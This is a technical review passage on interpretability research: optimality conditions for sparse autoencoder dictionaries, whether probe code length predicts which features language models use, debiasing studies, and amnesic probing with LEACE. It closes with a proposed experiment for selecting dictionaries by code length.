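Recovery theorems give conditions under which training should find the planted features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) describes two recent examples for SAEs. Cui and colleagues (2026) prove recovery when features are extremely sparse and no two have a positive dot product. Tang and colleagues (2025) show that, if features are sparse enough, only the true features minimize an approximate version of the training loss. These results depend on how the data are generated, as do the uniqueness theorems that researchers use to argue for repeatable SAEs. For example, the penalty in Mencattini and colleagues' identity disappears if at most one concept is active at a time, but SAEs for language models typically have dozens or hundreds of active features.

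Dorrell asks instead what any optimal dictionary must look like, whatever produced the data. He studies the standard loss, which adds a penalty on the total size of the coefficients to the squared error, and assumes an ideal encoder. For two features with nonnegative coefficients $z_1$ and $z_2$, let $\mu_2$ be the average of $z_2$ and $\theta$ the angle between their directions. If $z_2$ is sometimes zero, his condition reduces to

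$$-\cos\theta \ \text{ lies in the range of }\ \frac{z_2-\mu_2}{\mu_2}\ \text{ over inputs where } z_1 = 0.$$

The range includes any values between its smallest and largest, and the same condition must hold with the two features exchanged.

For "animal" and "dog", let $z_1$ be the animal feature. Whenever $z_1$ is zero, the dog feature is zero too, so the expression on the right is $-1$. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so both features must point in the same direction (own calculation). Two distinct features therefore cannot form an optimal pair if one is active only when the other is. The usual training loss rules out the natural hierarchy, as L0 does, and a code that treats features separately does not favor it.

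Features pass more easily when turning one off leaves the others free to vary over their full range. Independent sparse features meet this condition whatever the angle between their directions. Strongly correlated features can also pass if each sometimes reaches the extremes of its range while the other is off. Mutually exclusive categories are stable if their directions are perpendicular or if at least half of the inputs belong to none of them. Planted features with these properties are therefore easy tests for a dictionary, and success with them is weak evidence that it can find features that form a hierarchy.

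Dorrell also considers very wide dictionaries. With $N$ activations, having at least $N(N+1)/2$ features makes the problem convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. For 1,000 activations this requires 500,500 features (own calculation), so the result is of theoretical interest only. In this limit, the dictionary assigns a separate feature to every ray, or direction from the origin, on which data lie. Without a penalty for dictionary size, the optimum is then close to the lookup table that motivated the use of code length.

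Researchers can also check his conditions on real SAEs without knowing the true features. The SAEs he tested satisfied the conditions on their training dataset but increasingly failed them on more distant datasets. A dictionary can therefore be close to optimal for one collection of text and not for another, even though the same network produced the activations.

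## Whether code length tracks what a network uses

A property's code length depends on the activations at the layer a probe reads, but later layers determine whether the property affects the output. Suppose two networks share their first six layers and differ after that. A probe on layer 6 receives the same activations from both, so the code lengths are the same. One network may still base its answers on a word's part of speech while the other ignores it. A short code is therefore evidence that a network uses a property only if training tends to make networks use properties with short codes, which researchers have to establish by experiment.

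The XOR example, in which the activation is two independent fair bits $x_1$ and $x_2$, shows that a network can use a property with a long code and ignore one with a short code. If later layers output 1 when the bits differ, the output depends entirely on a property whose labels a linear probe cannot compress at all. If later layers output $x_1$ alone, a linear probe can still compress the labels for $x_2$ to almost nothing, although changing $x_2$ never changes the output.

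### Which cue a network adopts

Code length helps predict what a network will learn to use. When BERT, a pretrained language model, was fine-tuned (trained further) to judge whether one sentence implies another, it tended to accept any pair that shared the same words. It treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", even though probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a network relies on the cue that is easier to extract unless the training data contain enough evidence against it.

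They built 20 datasets of English sentences for a model to classify as grammatical or ungrammatical. Each dataset had a target cue that always gave the right label, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject. It also had a spurious cue, such as sentence length, that accompanied the target cue but could also occur alone in ungrammatical sentences. Lovering and colleagues varied the share of sentences with only the spurious cue from 0% to 50%, and recorded the lowest share at which the model's F1 score exceeded 0.99. They then compared this share with the ratio

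$$\frac{L(\text{spurious cue})}{L(\text{target cue})}$$

where each $L$ is an online code length. A high ratio means that the target cue is relatively easy to extract, so the model should need less evidence.

The rank correlation between this ratio and the evidence needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5, −0.58 for a recurrent network with pretrained word vectors and −0.50 for GPT-2. Squaring these values suggests that the ratio accounts for 25% to 67% of the variation in rank (own calculation). When the target cue was the easier one, models often learned it even if the two cues always occurred together in training.

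Lovering and colleagues let all the network's weights change while they computed the code lengths, so they measured how quickly the whole network learns each cue by itself. This is closer to the behaviour they wanted to predict than what an ordinary probe measures. Validation loss gave similar trends, so the relation is not specific to code length. For RoBERTa, the code length of the spurious cue alone did about as well as the ratio, with a correlation of −0.73. Lovering and colleagues note that they did not show that extractability causes a network to adopt a cue. They suggest testing this by first training a model on another task that makes the cue easier to extract.

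A simpler experiment with number sequences shows how large the effect can be. The spurious cue was the presence of the number 2, which took about 0.4 kilobits to encode over 200,000 sequences. When the target cue was the presence of the number 1, at 0.29 kilobits, the network needed only 200 contradicting examples to stop making errors. It still relied on the spurious cue after many more such examples when the target cue was whether the first and last numbers matched, at 398 kilobits. A uniform code would have taken only 200 kilobits, so the 398 figure partly reflects overconfident mistakes by classifiers trained on small blocks.

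*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the idea to fine-tuning with rewards. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) compares trained networks with an ideal compressor that uses whichever cue gives the shortest total code. As the dataset grows, the compressor switches entirely from one cue to another, because a more complicated rule then saves more bits in encoding the data than it adds to the two-part code, whereas real networks shift gradually and can rely on both cues at once. The shortest code can therefore predict the dominant cue without describing everything the network uses.

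### Gender information and biased predictions

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) asked whether code length predicts the behaviour of trained models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from short biographies, changing the training data in several ways to reduce gender bias. They used the online code to measure how easily a probe could read gender from the vector that the output layer receives.

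One of their bias measures is the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and the gap between the model's accuracy on women and men in that occupation. They also froze the fine-tuned network and retrained only its output layer on the original data to see how much bias the activations could still support.

| Training data | Compression of gender | Bias | Bias after retraining the output layer |
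|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by dropping examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered terms removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping examples more than halved the bias but hardly changed the code length, and most of the bias returned with a new output layer. Across nine bias measures, compression explained between 0.1% and 35% of the variance before the output layer was retrained. Afterwards it explained between 5% and 57%, and the share rose for eight of the nine measures. Code length therefore better predicted what a new output layer would learn to use than what the existing one used.

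In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues left RoBERTa's weights unchanged and trained only an output layer on the balanced data with dropped examples. The bias measure fell to 0.15, so the network's behaviour changed, but its activations, and therefore the code length of gender, stayed the same. A randomly initialised RoBERTa gave a compression of 5.61, higher than the 4.12 of the model fine-tuned on the original data, although the random model had never learned to use gender.

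The relation was much stronger in coreference resolution, where a model decides which person a pronoun refers to. Compression explained 78% to 84% of the variance in seven of ten bias measures, but at most 22% in the other three. The high figures partly reflect a contrast between two groups of models. Those trained on additional sentences with male entities replaced by female ones had compressions of about 1.5 and low bias, while the others had compressions of about 2 and high bias. This change to the training data could have lowered both compression and bias without either affecting the other.

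Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found a relation in the opposite direction. They studied misleading cues in datasets, such as the word overlap that had misled BERT. The debiasing methods they tested train a weak model to pick up the cue and use its predictions to discourage the main model from relying on it. On test pairs where every word of the second sentence appears in the first but the first does not imply the second, ordinary BERT was right 38.9% of the time and one debiased version 75.3%. Yet a linear probe's compression of the cue rose from 3.2 to 4.8.

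Models more robust to a cue had a shorter code for it in six of seven combinations of dataset and cue. Each correlation covered only six to eight models, and none is significant at the 5% level by itself (own calculation). In a more direct comparison that supports the result, Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened one debiasing method in steps, and the cue became easier to extract.

The debiased models may still use the cue, since a network might have to detect word overlap to discount it. Accuracy on difficult examples shows whether the cue causes errors, but testing whether the output depends on the cue requires intervening on the activations.

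### Removing a property from the activations

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) made such an intervention on BERT. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, removed the directions it used from the activations, and repeated this until a linear classifier could do no better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words, using the removal of the same number of random directions as a control. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, because in this version of the test it could see the word it had to predict.

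| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy (%) | Word accuracy, random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase start | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Phrase end | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

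Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the output doesn't require. The probe was about 25 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label, yet removing the boundary information slightly improved word prediction. This result applies only to the end of the network, since earlier layers may use phrase boundaries to compute something else.

Elazar and colleagues also conclude that probe accuracy does not correlate with importance. They print a rank correlation of 8.5, which is impossible. Recalculating it from their table gives −0.09 if importance is the loss of word accuracy, and 0.58 if it is the extra loss compared with random removal (own calculation). With only six properties, neither value differs significantly from zero. The number of directions removed also varied between properties, from 22 to 738, and the more directions were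 removed, the more word accuracy fell. They acknowledge that these differences make it hard to compare the importance of properties.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests. With the original method, random removal did more damage in two of the three than removing the property did. They then tried two methods that are more precise, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection removes one direction per label, $w_i = u_i - u_r$, where $u_i$ is the average activation for label $i$ and $u_r$ is the average for the rest. Unlike mean projection, LEACE is guaranteed to remove all linearly readable information about the property.

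Word accuracy fell from 94.1% to 86.8% when LEACE removed dependency information, to 71.0% when it removed fine parts of speech, and to 90.2% when it removed coarse ones. Removing random directions left accuracy above 93%. BERT therefore uses this information, but less than the original experiment suggested. Coarse part of speech was the easiest to read, yet removing it had the smallest effect, although LEACE also removed fewer directions for it.

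All of these methods remove only what a linear classifier can read. The XOR example shows that nonlinear later layers can use information on which a linear probe does no better than chance. Elazar and colleagues' claim that a network cannot use information when a probe performs at chance therefore fails for linear probes in such networks. Linear removal can show that a network doesn't use some linearly readable information, but it can miss information that the network uses in a form a linear classifier cannot read.

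### Properties a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence implies another, using only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Tense was the same in every example, so it could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from new sentences with 82.8% accuracy for one recurrent network, compared with 82.9% when the same network had trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses.

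Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When the network learned its word vectors from scratch, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. In a separate experiment, Ravichander and colleagues inserted an irrelevant letter at random into half of a set of letter strings. A probe could still detect the letter well above chance, and detection improved when the network had more units.

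Neither Elazar and colleagues nor Ravichander and colleagues measured code length, so their results are direct evidence only against inferring use from accuracy. Code length would probably help with the weaker cases. A probe that is right 63% of the time and always equally confident saves only 5% of the bits on a balanced yes-or-no property. At 83% accuracy it saves about a third (own calculation), so code length would still show that tense was easy to read from the networks with pretrained word vectors. A direct test would be to compute code lengths for many properties, remove each property with equally precise methods, and check whether removing those with shorter codes has larger effects.

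### Connecting a dictionary's error to the output

Studies of dictionaries usually report L0 and reconstruction error instead of code length, and neither reliably predicts what happens when researchers intervene. In the sanity checks by Korznikov and colleagues, an SAE with a random decoder left far more reconstruction error than a trained one but was only moderately worse at editing facts. Larger SAEs can also be worse for steering a model despite their lower training loss.

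Researchers can tie the code more closely to use by limiting how much the output changes, or how much the network's loss rises, when a reconstruction $\hat h$ replaces the activation $h$. For a small error $e = h - \hat h$, the KL divergence between the original and new output distributions is approximately

$$\tfrac12\, e^{\mathsf T} F e$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output is to each direction at that activation. Errors in directions that the output ignores cost nothing.

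In the earlier example, the variance is 16 in a direction that later layers ignore and 1 in a direction they use. If the code may leave an error of 0.25 in each direction, it needs 3 bits for the first and 1 for the second. If only the output matters, it can drop the first direction and use 1 bit in total instead of 4 (own calculation).

However, an output tolerance applies to the whole reconstruction, not to individual features. The dictionaries $\{a, d\}$ and $\{a,\ a+d\}$ for cats and dogs both reconstruct every activation exactly, so neither changes the output. The average loss also barely changes when a rare feature is lost. If a feature is active on one token in a million and losing it raises the loss on that token by 5 bits, the average rises by only 0.000005 bits per token (own calculation).

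A dictionary can preserve the output while misrepresenting how the network computes it. Suppose later layers compute the XOR of $x_1$ and $x_2$. An SAE could have two features, $\max(0, x_1-x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2-x_1)$, that both decode to the direction of the first bit. It then replaces $(x_1,x_2)$ with $(y,0)$, where $y$ is their XOR. The output doesn't change, because the XOR of $y$ and 0 is $y$. If each is coded separately, the two features take 1.62 bits per input and the original bits take 2 (own calculation), so code length would favour features that encode the XOR over the bits the network computes it from. Requiring the SAE to also preserve activations in later layers would make this substitution harder.

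### An experiment that could decide

To test whether code length selects features that a network uses, researchers could train SAEs of one type on the same layer, with many widths, sparsity levels and seeds. They would keep only the SAEs that have the same squared error and cause the same rise in the network's loss. They would then choose some of these by code length, some by L0, some by an interpretability score and some at random. Measuring code length with both separate and joint codes would show whether the choice depended on the coding scheme.

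They would then use each group of SAEs to change behaviours specified in advance, such as naming a word's first letter or making a verb agree with its subject. The features would have to come from one set of text and the test results from another. A good set of features would change the intended behaviour strongly and other behaviours little, compared with random changes of the same size. Wide dictionaries have narrower features, so comparing groups of features that change the activation by the same amount would be fairer than comparing single features.

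If the SAEs with the shortest codes gave stronger and more specific control than SAEs chosen by L0 or at random, that would be some evidence that code length identifies units of computation. If they did no better, code length would measure only compactness.

No published study seems to have chosen a feature dictionary by code length and then used it to intervene on a network. *Interpretability as Compression* used code length to choose SAEs for images of digits, so there was no network to intervene on. *Structuring Sparsity* intervened on pretzels in an image generator, but with a block size that its code-length comparison had not selected. Korznikov and colleagues edited facts with several kinds of SAE but chose none of them by code length.
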